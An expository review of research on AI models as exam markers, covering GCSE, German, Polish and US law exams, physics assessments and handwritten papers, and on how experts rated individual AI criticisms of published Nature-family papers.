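*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) used mock exams for GCSEs, the national exams that pupils in most of the UK take at about 16. Two examiners independently marked every answer. On English essays, they agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of .65, while GPT-5.5's agreement with them averaged .75, a larger difference than chance would readily explain. A flawless marker would reach about .81 against examiners of this reliability, so GPT-5.5 was closer to the examiners' shared judgement than either examiner was to the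 other.

A study with only one of those examiners would have reported a QWK of about .75 but could not have shown that this was better than a second examiner. The result does not carry over directly to degree work. It rests on eight questions, and the study comes from Medly AI, a company that sells AI tutoring and wrote the mock exams. The pupils were also answering to a detailed mark scheme. In the creative writing task that Fox and colleagues give as an example, 16 of the 40 marks were for vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and punctuation, so the examiners wanted marks to depend partly on the surface of the writing.

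## Exam answers marked against a rubric or against each other

Some exam answers give a marker many more fixed points to check than psychology and bioscience essays do. A physics derivation, for example, ends in a number, and a legal opinion has to apply particular rules to particular facts. Emirtekin (2025) reviewed 49 studies of AI marking. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) reports that their results ranged from .45 to .99 in QWK and from .38 to .95 in correlation with human markers. An AI marker at the bottom of that range does about as well as those that marked psychology at Nottingham, and one at the top gives nearly the same marks as the examiner. Emirtekin links the differences to the model, the prompt, the form of the answers, the detail of the rubric and the language, so an average over all 49 studies would be a poor guide to any one exam.

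### Law exams with and without a rubric

In a German law exam, students read about a situation, such as a resident ignoring a city's ban on feeding pigeons, and write a legal opinion on it. They have to identify each legal question, state what the rule requires, test the facts against it and reach a result. Examiners mark the opinion from 0 to 18, and the pass mark is 4.

In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models mark 87 legal opinions by students. Sixteen were on the pigeon case, from a mock public law exam, and 71 were on a criminal case that students had worked on at home. The models marked the opinions with four different amounts of guidance. The table gives the agreement (QWK) for three models.

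| Guidance | GPT-5, public law | GPT-5, criminal law | Gemini 2.5 Pro, public law | Gemini 2.5 Pro, criminal law | GPT-5.1, public law | GPT-5.1, criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rubric nor solution | .576 | .309 | .568 | .161 | .596 | .181 |
| Sample solution | .793 | .392 | .676 | .430 | .470 | .151 |
| Rubric | .846 | .557 | .860 | .475 | .399 | .145 |
| Both | .911 | .599 | .884 | .565 | .361 | .086 |

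For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rubric helped more than the sample solution, although the solution contained more law. Al Zubaer and colleagues suggest that a solution shows what a perfect answer contains but not what each part is worth. Nagl summarises an earlier study of the public-law exam in which a marking scheme also helped human markers, cutting the spread between their grades from 5.25 points to 2.94.

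Corsi and colleagues found that a full rubric did not improve psychology marking, but they used a university-wide rubric, which describes what "good" or "excellent" work looks like in any essay. The law rubrics list the points that a particular case calls for. Across legal studies, Nagl finds that general criteria alone produce poor agreement and that material written for the specific task produces the largest gains.

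GPT-5.1 is an exception. It did best with no guidance and worst with all of it, and nobody has explained why. Its successor, GPT-5.2, reached .873 in public law with the rubric and solution. So a department that has tested one version of a model cannot assume the next will respond to the same instructions in the same way.

GPT-5's QWK of .911 in public law equals the agreement between the instructor who set the exam and assistants who used his rubric. But it comes from 16 opinions on one case, and Al Zubaer and colleagues call it preliminary. With so few scripts, even random marks produced QWKs with a standard deviation of .365. Marks with a high QWK can also still contain errors that matter to students. GPT-5's marks differed from the instructor's by two or more points on a third of the public-law opinions, and were usually higher when they did. They differed from the human mark by as much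 on 58% of the criminal-law opinions.

The lower agreement in criminal law does not show that criminal law itself is harder to mark. Students had months to write the criminal-case opinions, which averaged about 6,600 words, and five hours to write the others, which averaged about 1,500. Research assistants gave the reference marks instead of the instructor. A legal expert wrote the criminal-law rubric afterwards and may have weighted the parts differently from the instructor. No second set of marks exists for these scripts, so nobody knows how closely two human markers would have agreed.

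Combining models helped more here than it had for psychology essays. In public law, the median mark of three large open-weight models reached a QWK of .881, compared with .790 for the best of the three. In criminal law, the best combination took the lowest mark from three smaller models and reached .488, compared with .336 for the best of those three. Taking the lowest mark crudely corrects for generous marking, so some of this gain probably came from lowering the marks rather than from judging the opinions better.

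### An AI marker beside three human reviewers

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) uses more human marks for comparison. Three reviewers, from a pool of five, independently marked each of 45 solutions to German legal cases. A third of the solutions were written by people without AI, a third by people using it and a third by AI models, and the reviewers did not know which were which. The AI marker, GPT-5.4-mini, had a sample solution and ten general criteria taken from German marking practice.

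The AI marks correlated at .76 with the reviewers' average. They differed from it by an average of 10.8 points out of 100 and were neither generous nor harsh overall. The three human marks for a solution typically spanned 23.9 points, so the AI marks fell within the ordinary range of human disagreement.

That comparison favours the AI marker, because the gap between two extremes is always larger than the distance from an average. A fairer comparison uses reliability. A single reviewer's marks had a reliability of .63, so they should correlate with the true scores at about √.63, or .79. The average of three reviewers had a reliability of .84. Dividing the AI marks' correlation with that average, .76, by √.84 gives an estimated correlation of .83 with the true scores. By this rough estimate, GPT-5.4-mini marked about as well as one of the reviewers.

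Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the AI marker could replace each reviewer. The test compares how close the AI's marks and that reviewer's marks each come to the other reviewers' marks, with an allowance for the lower cost of AI. On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini passed for three of the five reviewers, but with so few reviewers and solutions, the true pass rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. On AI-written solutions, it passed for none of the five, and its correlation with the reviewers' average fell to .64. Testing an AI marker only on AI-written answers may therefore give a misleading picture of how it would mark students.

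Guidance had a similar effect on the marking of law finals in the United States. In *Grading Machines*, Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026) had AI re-mark final exams in civil procedure, contracts, torts and corporations. Nagl reports that the study covered 205 scripts and that GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at .66 to .80 with a bare instruction and at .78 to .93 with the professor's rubric. Agreement was closest with the most detailed rubric, but asking for a separate score on every element did not improve it. Older models had struggled with that much detail. AlGhamdi describes a thermodynamics exam from 2024 in which GPT-4 could apply only a few rubric items at a time.

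One professor marked a question twice, and the two sets of marks were closer to each other than to GPT-5's, though the difference could be chance. The professor's own consistency is a demanding standard for a model, because both of the professor's markings reflect the same preferences. When Cope and colleagues reviewed the largest disagreements, they found mistakes by both the professor and the model. Eric Posner, one of the team, argues in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that every exam probably has "a distribution of reasonable grades" and no single objective one.

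But a correlation cannot show whether an AI marker would pass the right students. Nagl and colleagues checked this for the German cases and found that agreement on pass or fail, corrected for chance, was .60.

### High marks for judgments that failed

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it take an exam that includes writing a judgment on a given case in two hours. To pass, a candidate needs 50 points out of 100 and must not make a "cardinal" error, one serious enough to fail the judgment by itself.

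In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models attempt the 2025 exam: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a much smaller Polish model. The models could search a database of earlier rulings, which human candidates could not. The official committee marked the three judgments, and GPT-4o then marked them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

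| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4.1: AI marker | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee | Claude 4 Sonnet: AI marker | Bielik 2.6: committee | Bielik 2.6: AI marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Logic of the ruling (10) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
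| Language and style (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| **Total (100)** | **37** | **88** | **30** | **90** | **8** | **85** |

The committee gave all three judgments failing grades, both for their point totals and for cardinal errors. GPT-4o gave each at least 85 points and separated the best from the worst by only 5 points, compared with the committee's 29.

The two sets of marks were fairly close on language but differed widely on law and facts. Across the three judgments, the committee found citations of provisions that did not exist or did not apply, the wrong kind of judicial panel, and costs charged to the wrong party. Bielik's judgment was dated before the appeal it decided. GPT-4.1's judgment read like a real ruling but, according to the committee, dealt with a legal problem that was not in the case.

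An answer with a fatal error can pass under a points scheme even if the marker scores every line correctly. Because the total is the sum of the lines, an error can lose no more than the maximum for its line. A judgment with no points for legal provisions and full points for everything else would score 70, well above the pass mark, despite having no valid legal basis. The rule on cardinal errors exists for such cases, but it is separate from the 100 points, and GPT-4o received no criterion that covered it.

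An obvious fix is to ask about fatal errors separately, and to fail any script that contains one or cap its mark, whatever its total. Examiners would have to agree in advance on which errors are fatal, and Nagl notes that they often do not. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught the Polish judgments.

Even without the rule, GPT-4o would have failed all three if it had applied the existing criteria as the committee did. The criterion for legal provisions was whether the judgment used "existing, necessary and applicable laws". GPT-4o gave nearly full marks to judgments that cited laws in the expected style, whether or not they were the right laws. The committee members also took the judgments for competent work at first, and changed their minds only on closer reading.

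Three judgments are too few to show how often an AI marker makes this kind of mistake, and none was written by a student. GPT-4o was also a weak marker by the standards of 2025. When Al Zubaer and colleagues gave it a rubric and a sample solution, its QWK was .466 in public law and .145 in criminal law, far below GPT-5's. A newer model might well do better on the Polish judgments, but Karp and colleagues tested only GPT-4o.

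### Sound answers that depart from the model solution

Marking against a checklist can also be too harsh, because a sample solution usually follows only one line of argument. Many legal questions have more than one defensible answer, and German examination law forbids examiners to mark a well-argued one as wrong.

Suppose a rubric gives 4 points for deciding whether two people made a contract and 6 for deciding whether the seller broke it. The sample solution finds that there was a contract. A student argues, defensibly, that there was none, so the question of breach never arises. Marked out of 10, this student can get at most 4. If the examiner rescales the mark so that 4 points count as full marks, the student can get a perfect score for less than half the work. Nagl concludes that the examiner must add a separate path to the rubric for such answers, with its own points and a comparable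 total.

Now suppose the student was wrong about the contract. Skipping the question of breach then follows from that mistake, and deducting all 6 points for the omission may punish the same mistake twice. To mark fairly, the AI marker has to judge later steps against the student's earlier conclusion rather than the sample solution.

There are signs that AI markers have trouble with answers that depart from the reference solution. In Nagl and colleagues' study, many of GPT-5.4-mini's disagreements with the reviewers were about results that a solution had reached by a different route from the reference. In a Thai bar-exam study that Nagl describes, three examiners split over how to mark answers on a point the regulations did not cover. Of 26 AI markers, 22 gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the minority's equally defensible reading. However, that dispute was not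 about a student's choice of route. Nagl's review, which runs to October 2026, found no study that had deliberately tested an AI marker of legal answers with alternative solutions or follow-on errors.

Rubrics cause the same problem for human markers. Posner observes that a detailed rubric brings AI and human marks closer together but leaves less room to reward a creative or unexpected answer. AI and human markers can therefore agree closely because both overlooked the same good idea.

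### Physics questions, essays and plots

A physics experiment shows that AI markers depend strongly on the solution they receive. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on three kinds of work at Durham University. Because all the work was in physics, differences between the results are due more to the kind of answer than to the subject.

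| Work | Number marked | Guidance | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 771 | No solution | .61 to .69 |
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 | No solution | .72 to .85 |
| | | Correct solution | .82 to .89 |
| | | False solution | .59 to .74 |
| Short essays | 55 scripts | Marking guidance and marked examples | Near zero |
| Plots | 1,400 | General quality scale | Above .83 |

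The researchers made the false solutions by corrupting the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying the answer by ten. On the school and textbook questions, the average error of the five models' combined mark was 12.7% of the available marks with no solution, 8.3% with the correct one and 31.6% with the false one. On answers that deserved full marks, the models deducted an average of 29% to 60%, depending on the model. The prompt had told them to compare each answer strictly with the solution, so they were partly doing as instructed. But if a department's answer key contained a mistake, the models would repeat it on every script, whereas a human marker might notice after several good students' answers failed to match the key.

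The rank correlations fell much less than accuracy did. Most wrong answers were still wrong when marked against a false solution, and partly correct working could still earn credit, so better answers still tended to score higher than worse ones.

These results for structured questions are probably optimistic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote all the answers. Durham's rules prevented the use of student scripts. Yeadon and colleagues treat the agreement as an upper bound on what AI markers would achieve with real students, who may make different kinds of mistakes.

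Each essay script contained five short pieces of about 300 words, on subjects such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Without examples, the AI marks averaged 52 and were more spread out than the human marks, which averaged 66. Guidance on the expected content raised the AI average by about one mark. The researchers then added five scripts with their human marks, chosen to range from the weakest to the strongest. The AI average rose to 64, and the average error of the five models' combined mark fell to 3.2 points out of 100. The models still did not rank the scripts in the same order as the human markers.

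A marker can get the average and spread right without being able to tell strong work from weak. In an example from Yeadon and colleagues, five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker gives them 20, 18, 16, 14 and 12. The average and spread are exactly right, but the ranking is reversed. The marked examples given to the models showed that most scripts get a mark in the 60s, so any mark in that range will usually be close to the human one, regardless of the essay's content.

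Even with all their examples, the AI marks had an error of 3.2 points. The published figures suggest that giving every script the same average mark would have been more accurate, with a typical error of about 2.3 points. This is well below the human marks' standard deviation of 6.1 because most of that spread was disagreement between markers, which largely cancels out in the average of five markers used as the reference.

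The five human markers barely agreed with each other, so these results don't show that the models judged the essays worse than people did. The average rank correlation between two human markers was .054, and the reliability of a single marker was .035. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of all five has a reliability of only .15, so even a perfect marker would correlate with it at about .39. Comparing AI markers with such a noisy average on 55 scripts is unlikely to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. The human markers had used the same guidance as the models, so guidance on content was not enough to give people a shared standard either.

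The models did far better on plots that students and AI had produced at the end of programming exercises. Three people marked each plot from 0 to 5, as did the three of the five AI models that could read images. There was no detailed rubric, but a marker can see whether a plot has correct data, sensible axes, labels and units. Rank correlations with the human marks exceeded .83. The models also had the advantage of seeing the notebook that led up to the plot, while the human markers saw only the finished document.

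### Handwritten computing papers

Most students still write exams by hand, so a model that marks them must also read handwriting. AlGhamdi teaches a computer graphics course at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia and tested Claude Code, a version of Claude that can carry out long tasks by itself, by having it mark the course's midterm exam. The exam had seven questions worth 20 marks in total, and students answered in a mixture of Arabic and English. The questions included multiple choice, short answers, drawings and a choice between two competing explanations.

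In April 2026, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, marked 60 papers in about 45 minutes. It split the work between ten copies of the model, which used the same rubric but had no access to each other's marks. AlGhamdi marked 20 of the papers himself without seeing the AI's marks. The two sets of marks had a correlation of .97 and differed by an average of .85 of a mark out of 20. Most of that difference arose because the AI marked more generously than he did, by .68 of a mark on average. When the AI marked another 15 papers twice, a week apart, the intraclass correlation between the two rounds was .96.

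The results are impressive for handwritten papers in two languages, but they come from one course and one human marker, who also wrote the study. He had taught the material and set the standard, so the study shows how well Claude Code followed his marking, not whether other lecturers would have agreed with it. Total scores also include multiple-choice questions, on which two careful markers will rarely differ, so the correlation for the whole paper may be higher than for its harder questions.

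Drawings gave the least reliable results. Claude Code sometimes looked at the wrong part of a hand-drawn diagram or misread which option a student had chosen after crossing one out. It also gave credit for the right keywords in answers that showed no understanding of the concept. A student who writes that a method "uses interpolation between vertices" may know what that involves or may only remember the phrase. If the rubric lists the phrase, a marker who looks for it will give the same credit either way.

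An earlier study by Flodén (2025), which AlGhamdi discusses, found a related fault in ChatGPT 3.5. When marking 463 master's-level exam answers, it often accepted material that answered a similar question instead of the one the examiner had asked, a mistake the teachers did not make. A rubric can guard against this by requiring the student to connect the terms, for instance by explaining why interpolation gives a smooth surface in the case at hand. However, this makes the rubric harder to write and the mark harder to check.

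More specific criteria have corrected overly generous marking in other subjects. In another study that AlGhamdi reviews, ChatGPT-4 marked 60 short medical answers too high by an average of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. This difference disappeared when the researchers supplied a rubric for each question, but many individual marks still differed from the human mark by a full point or more.

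### Comparing answers in pairs

Marking against a rubric is not the only option. In comparative judgement, a marker reads two answers and decides only which is better. Different markers compare different pairs, and a statistical model turns their decisions into a single scale. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer a quality score and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

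where a and b are the quality scores of the two answers. Equal answers each win half the time. An answer that is one unit better wins about 73% of the time, and one that is two units better wins about 88%. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the decisions. Comparing every pair among 100 scripts would take 4,950 decisions, so in practice markers judge a sample of the pairs.

Comparing answers with each other is attractive because nobody has to decide whether an essay is worth 62 or 67. A severe marker and a lenient one can still agree on which of two answers is better. The method also avoids the usual form of compression, where marks bunch in the middle, because no one gives marks.

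Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested rubric scoring against pairwise comparison on 30 legal tasks. They used AI to write answers at three intended levels of quality. Practising attorneys then gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise comparisons. Rankings from the comparisons had an average rank correlation of .908 with the intended order, versus .150 for those from the rubric scores.

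A single choice between two answers matched the intended order only 67% of the time. The overall ranking was much better because it combined about 50 choices per task, just as a panel of law professors is more reliable than one professor. But the attorneys gave about as many rubric scores, so the number of judgements alone does not explain the gap. Nagl points out that the rubrics came from an existing set of legal tasks and that nobody had checked them against marked answers. The three levels of answer also differed in every respect, which suits an overall judgement. Real students' answers are more often good on one issue and weak on another, and a rubric can record that.

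The advantage of comparing pairs was much smaller for an AI marker. GPT-5.4's rankings correlated with the attorneys' at .38 when it compared pairs and at .20 when it used the rubric. On the real exam scripts in Cope and colleagues' study, GPT-5 agreed with the professor no better when it compared pairs using the rubric than when it used the rubric to give each script a mark. Pairwise comparison may therefore help most where the rubric is poor, or where markers cannot agree on how to use it.

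No More Marking, a British company that runs comparative judgement of pupils' writing for schools, has added AI judges that compare scripts alongside teachers. Where a teacher and an AI judge have compared the same pairs, the school can see how often they disagree. Agreement on easy pairs means little, since almost any judge can tell an excellent script from a very weak one. It is more useful to check how well the AI judges compare scripts of similar quality, and whether their mistakes favour one kind of writing.

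When AI judges compare two answers, they can favour whichever comes first, or the longer one. Running each comparison twice, with the order reversed, exposes the order bias but not the length bias. Adding more comparisons by the same model won't fix the length bias either, and will make a wrong ranking look more certain.

A ranking also has to be converted into grades to be useful to a student. Someone must decide where the pass mark falls, usually by including scripts with known grades in the ranking. Without them, the result depends on who else took the exam, so the same answer could rank near the top in a weak year and in the middle in a strong one.

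The greatest loss when answers are marked against each other is the reasons for the mark. A marker using a rubric can tell a student that she identified the right rule but did not apply it to the second buyer, whereas comparisons show only that her script was judged better than some and worse than the rest. A marker could write down a reason for each choice, criterion by criterion, and compare every script with a few that have known grades, but Nagl found no test of that combination on legal answers.

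## Experts' ratings of single AI comments on research papers

Most tests of AI reviewers have compared their overall scores or accept-or-reject advice with those of human reviewers, without asking experts to check individual criticisms. But two reviews can reach the same verdict for different reasons, some of them wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers, which took 469 hours.

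The papers came out in *Nature* and its sister journals between January 2020 and October 2025, 73 of them in *Nature Communications*. They cover the physical, biological and health sciences. The journals had released the reviewers' reports for every paper. The authors had also posted each manuscript publicly before review, so AI and human reviewers could assess the same version. The researchers manually split the first-round reports of up to three human reviewers per paper into review items, each a single criticism of one aspect of the paper.

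GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the AI reviews in December 2025. They worked as agents that could open the manuscript, figures, supplementary files and code, run programs, and search the web except for the publishers' sites. Their instructions were to give no more than five items, the most important first, with quoted evidence for each, and to leave out minor issues. The prompt also included a warning that experts would check their claims.

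### Three questions about each criticism

The scientists rated papers in their own subfields. They asked up to three questions about each item and stopped when it failed one:

- **Correctness:** is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any doubt about any part of it made the item "not correct".
- **Significance:** would dealing with the point improve the paper? A significant item scored 2, a marginal one (such as a typing error) scored 1, and one that the reviewer should have left out scored 0.
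- **Evidence:** does the item give enough evidence or reasoning to support its main point?

An item passed all three tests if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had sufficient evidence.

For 27 of the papers, a second expert rated the same 908 items independently. The two experts agreed on correctness for 85.8% of items, on significance for 59.9% and on evidence for 88.0%. Most items passed the correctness and evidence tests, so two experts who said yes nearly every time would often agree on them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only .28 for correctness, .31 for significance and .12 for evidence. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings and gives .82, .44 and .86 respectively.

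In the published counts, both experts judged the criticism incorrect in 25 of the 340 AI items, and they split over another 42. Of the 568 human items, they both rejected 11 and split over 87. When one expert rejected an AI item, the other therefore did so about 54% of the time, compared with 20% for human items. The AI reviewers' mistakes were easier to recognise, but they were also more common, with both experts rejecting 7.4% of the AI items and 1.9% of the human ones.

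### Fewer correct criticisms but more important ones

Each expert also picked the best and worst human reviews of the paper. The table compares these with the AI reviews, using the average of the figures for each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
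| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were correct less often than the top-rated human, but they raised more significant points when they were correct. Chance would not readily explain GPT-5.2's lead on items that passed all three tests, though it could readily explain the smaller leads of Claude and Gemini.

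In the pooled ratings, GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the top-rated humans but still came out ahead, because fewer of its correct items were insignificant. Of every 100 items from the humans, 94 were correct, 50 were correct and significant, and 48 also had enough evidence. For GPT-5.2, the numbers were 87, 59 and 59. Evidence made little difference, since nearly every correct and significant item had enough of it.

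Ratings of whole reviews were less favourable to the AI reviewers. CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, a summary on the website of the team's own reviewing tool, reports that GPT-5.2's review matched or exceeded the top-rated human review on 48.6% of papers, Claude's on 32.1% and Gemini's on 30.3%. Ties counted in the AI's favour, so experts rated the best human review above GPT-5.2's on the other 51.4%. This was a demanding standard, because the expert had chosen the best of up to three human reviews after reading them all. GPT-5.2's review matched or exceeded the lowest-rated human review on 73.4% of papers, Claude's on 68.8% and Gemini's on 59.6%.

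### The five-item limit and other features of the design

The limit of five items seems more likely to have raised the AI's percentages in the table than to have lowered them, although Kim and colleagues describe it as "a stricter bar for AI". Nobody told the human reviewers to stop at five or to leave out small points. Their reviews averaged 8.8 items, and one had 72. A review that reports only five serious problems scores 100% on significance, but adding five typing errors to the same review would lower its score to 50%.

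The top-rated human reviewer made about twice as many fully useful criticisms per review as GPT-5.2, along with more that mattered little. The top-rated human raised about 10.4 items per review, of which 5.0 passed all three tests, while GPT-5.2 raised about 4.1, of which 2.4 passed. The number of incorrect items was similar, at roughly 0.7 per review for the top-rated human and 0.5 for GPT-5.2.

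The five-item limit may not explain the whole advantage. In a later test, the researchers raised it to fifteen for a newer model, GPT-5.4. The average review grew from 3.6 items to 7.4, and the share of items that passed did not fall. But an AI judge rated those items, and its ratings were much more generous than the experts' had been.

GPT-5.2's lead also rests mainly on significance, where experts agreed least. Any shared bias among the experts could therefore have shifted the result. The rating sheets labelled the AI reviews as such, and the reviews' layout of claims, quotations and comments would have identified them anyway. Knowing which reviews were AI-written could have made experts harsher or more lenient. The layout probably helped the AI reviewers on evidence, because their prompt required quotations, while human reviewers have less need to quote a paper to its own authors.

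All 82 papers eventually passed peer review, so the ratings cannot show how well AI reviewers recognise a paper that no journal should publish. Tests with planted errors come closer to measuring this. Because the papers were published, the models may also have been trained on the final versions, or even on the reviewers' reports. Blocking the publishers' websites would not prevent this.

However, experts sometimes marked the AI reviewers down for using work published after the manuscript. Claude criticised a 2022 manuscript on neural networks for quantum physics by citing a study from 2024. The expert thought the claims were fine but marked the item incorrect because no reviewer in 2022 could have made them. In another review, Claude cited the published version of the paper it was reviewing.

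### How much the reviewers repeated one another

A journal asks several people to review a paper partly because they notice different things. To measure this, Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as similar only if they had the same target and made the same point about it. For example, if one reviewer complains that a figure lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, their criticisms have the same target but are not similar.

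There were 65,704 pairs of items to compare, so GPT-5.4 did the matching. On 164 pairs that people had already labelled, it recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. The researchers corrected for these errors with a standard formula:

true share of similar pairs = (share the judge called similar − 0.032) / 0.840

The correction matters most where similar pairs are rare. GPT-5.4 classified about 6% of the pairs from two human reviewers as similar, and the correction reduces this to 3.4%. For pairs from two different AI reviewers, the corrected figure is 20.9%.

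The sixfold difference is uncertain. The false-match rate comes from three mistakes on 94 pairs, none of them between two human reviewers, and the true human figure could be anywhere from 0 to 7.7%. The AI figure is also inflated because the AI reviews are short. If two reviewers share two concerns and agree on nothing else, 2 of the 16 possible pairs match (12.5%) when each lists four items, but only 2 of 81 (2.5%) when each lists nine.

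Still, the AI reviewers did repeat one another. All three criticised a paper on machine-learning models of atomic forces for the same comparison, in which the paper's method had 133 training examples and the competing method had 133,500. On a paper about deaths from extreme temperatures and COVID-19, GPT-5.2 and Gemini quoted the same sentence and made the same objection to it, and Claude made much the same point, citing a different passage. Experts complained about this kind of repetition in 28 comments.

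Coverage, the share of one reviewer's items that another also raised, is easier to interpret:

| Who else reviewed the paper | Share of a human reviewer's criticisms also raised |
|---|---|
| Another human | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 46.3% |

One AI reviewer was thus about as likely as a second human to raise a given human criticism. If three AI reviewers each raised 27% of the human criticisms independently, together they would raise about 61% (1 − 0.73³), but they actually raised 46%. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable, since some problems are obvious to everyone and others to almost no one. The three AI reviewers did better on the human items that passed all three tests, raising 59.2% of them. They also commented on 83.0% of the parts of the paper that the human reviewers had commented on, so they often discussed the same part as a human reviewer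 but raised a different problem.

Of the AI items, 26% had no similar item in any of the human reviews. Experts rated 81.8% of these new items correct, about the same share as for the other AI items, but gave them the top score for significance less often. Of the new items, 48.1% passed all three tests, so about one AI item in eight was both new and fully useful. That is between one and two per paper across all three AI reviewers, counting any repeats. This estimate is rough because the true share of new items could be anywhere from 16% to 35%. The judge might compare an AI item with two dozen human items, which gives it many chances to make a false match.

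These figures suggest that an editor would do better to add one AI reviewer to a human panel than to replace the panel with several AI reviewers. A second or third AI reviewer would add less than the first.

### Criticisms that experts in the field would not make

The scientists could also comment freely, and Kim and colleagues sorted 392 of their comments into 16 kinds of weakness and 6 kinds of strength. Because the experts chose what to mention, the counts do not show how often each fault occurred. The counts also include only comments on AI reviews, so they do not establish the paper's claim that human reviewers do not share these weaknesses. One expert remarked that neither an AI reviewer nor one of the human reviewers had read the earlier work that the reviewed paper cited.

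Ignorance of a field's norms accounted for the most comments, 54. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper from CERN, the European physics laboratory, for not giving outsiders enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The authors had fixed some parameters using simulations and had not published the values. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to release it with a paper.

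In an ecology paper, the factors of interest explained 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity, and Claude objected to using such weak models for global projections. The expert replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and added that 36% was impressive.

Both experts knew something that the AI reviewer apparently did not, but a field's norms do not settle whether a criticism is sound. A result of 36% may be excellent for ecology and still leave a global projection very uncertain, and the reply did not mention the models that explained only 5%. Some other expert comments in this group read more like admissions about the field. One expert dismissed a point about a physics paper with "Unfortunately, still common for physics community." Another thought GPT-5.2 was stricter about statistical rigour than machine-learning researchers now are. An outside reviewer who questions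 practices that insiders accept can be useful. Such criticism goes wrong when it treats an accepted practice as the authors' personal failing or demands that one paper correct it.

### Small points made large

Another 46 comments contained demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In a study of bacterial communities, the researchers kept reintroducing an invading species throughout the experiment. GPT-5.2 objected that the species' success might reflect these repeated introductions rather than the community's resistance. The expert found this too harsh because the researchers had not claimed that their result was universal.

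Claude criticised a brain-imaging paper for using gene data from healthy donors to explain abnormalities in patients. The expert accepted the point but called it non-constructive, since the authors could not realistically obtain better data. The comment was of little use as a request for revision, but readers would still benefit from knowing about the limitation, and a reviewer could ask the authors to state it in a sentence.

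Some of the AI reviewers' points were minor. GPT-5.2 devoted a whole item to a figure caption whose only fault, in the expert's view, was a typo (1,000 instead of 100). In 16 comments, experts complained of trivial criticisms, and in 9 they complained that the AI reviewer had exaggerated small mismatches between text and code into serious problems. The prompt may have encouraged this. It asked for significant issues, and although it allowed a review with none, every AI review had at least two items.

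### Claims that something is missing

In 37 comments, experts said that an AI reviewer had wrongly claimed that a paper omitted something, which anyone can check by reading the paper. For example, Claude criticised a paper on future air quality in China for not correcting a known fault in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution there. But the authors had made this correction and described, with an equation, how they adjusted the models' output to match pollution measurements from 2012 to 2017.

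Gemini commented that a paper on a powerful new MRI scanner did not describe its imaging methods. The methods section began with them, but the expert thought the model had missed them because they had no subheading of their own.

Kim and colleagues blame the agents' limited memory. An agent that has read many files replaces earlier material with a summary, which can omit a detail that matters later. This is plausible but untested. Gemini could take in about five times as much text at once as Claude, yet it received 15 of the 37 comments and Claude received 13. The MRI case also looks more like careless searching than forgetting.

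The study itself partly caused at least one of these mistakes. GPT-5.2 wrote that a paper's data files were missing, and one expert replied that they were all there. A second expert found that the files in the bundle supplied for the study were empty, although the full versions were online. Anyone who uses an AI reviewer should check that it received the complete paper and verify every alleged omission before acting on it.

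### Statistics and code

Experts most often praised the comments for statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments). GPT-5.2, for example, found a flaw in a paper that reported large gains in predicting which proteins interact. Researchers normally use one set of data to choose between versions of a model and keep another for the final test. The paper's code used the test data for both, which makes a model look better than it is. An expert confirmed this in the code. Gemini found that the program also added its own predictions about the test cases to the network from which it then predicted those cases.

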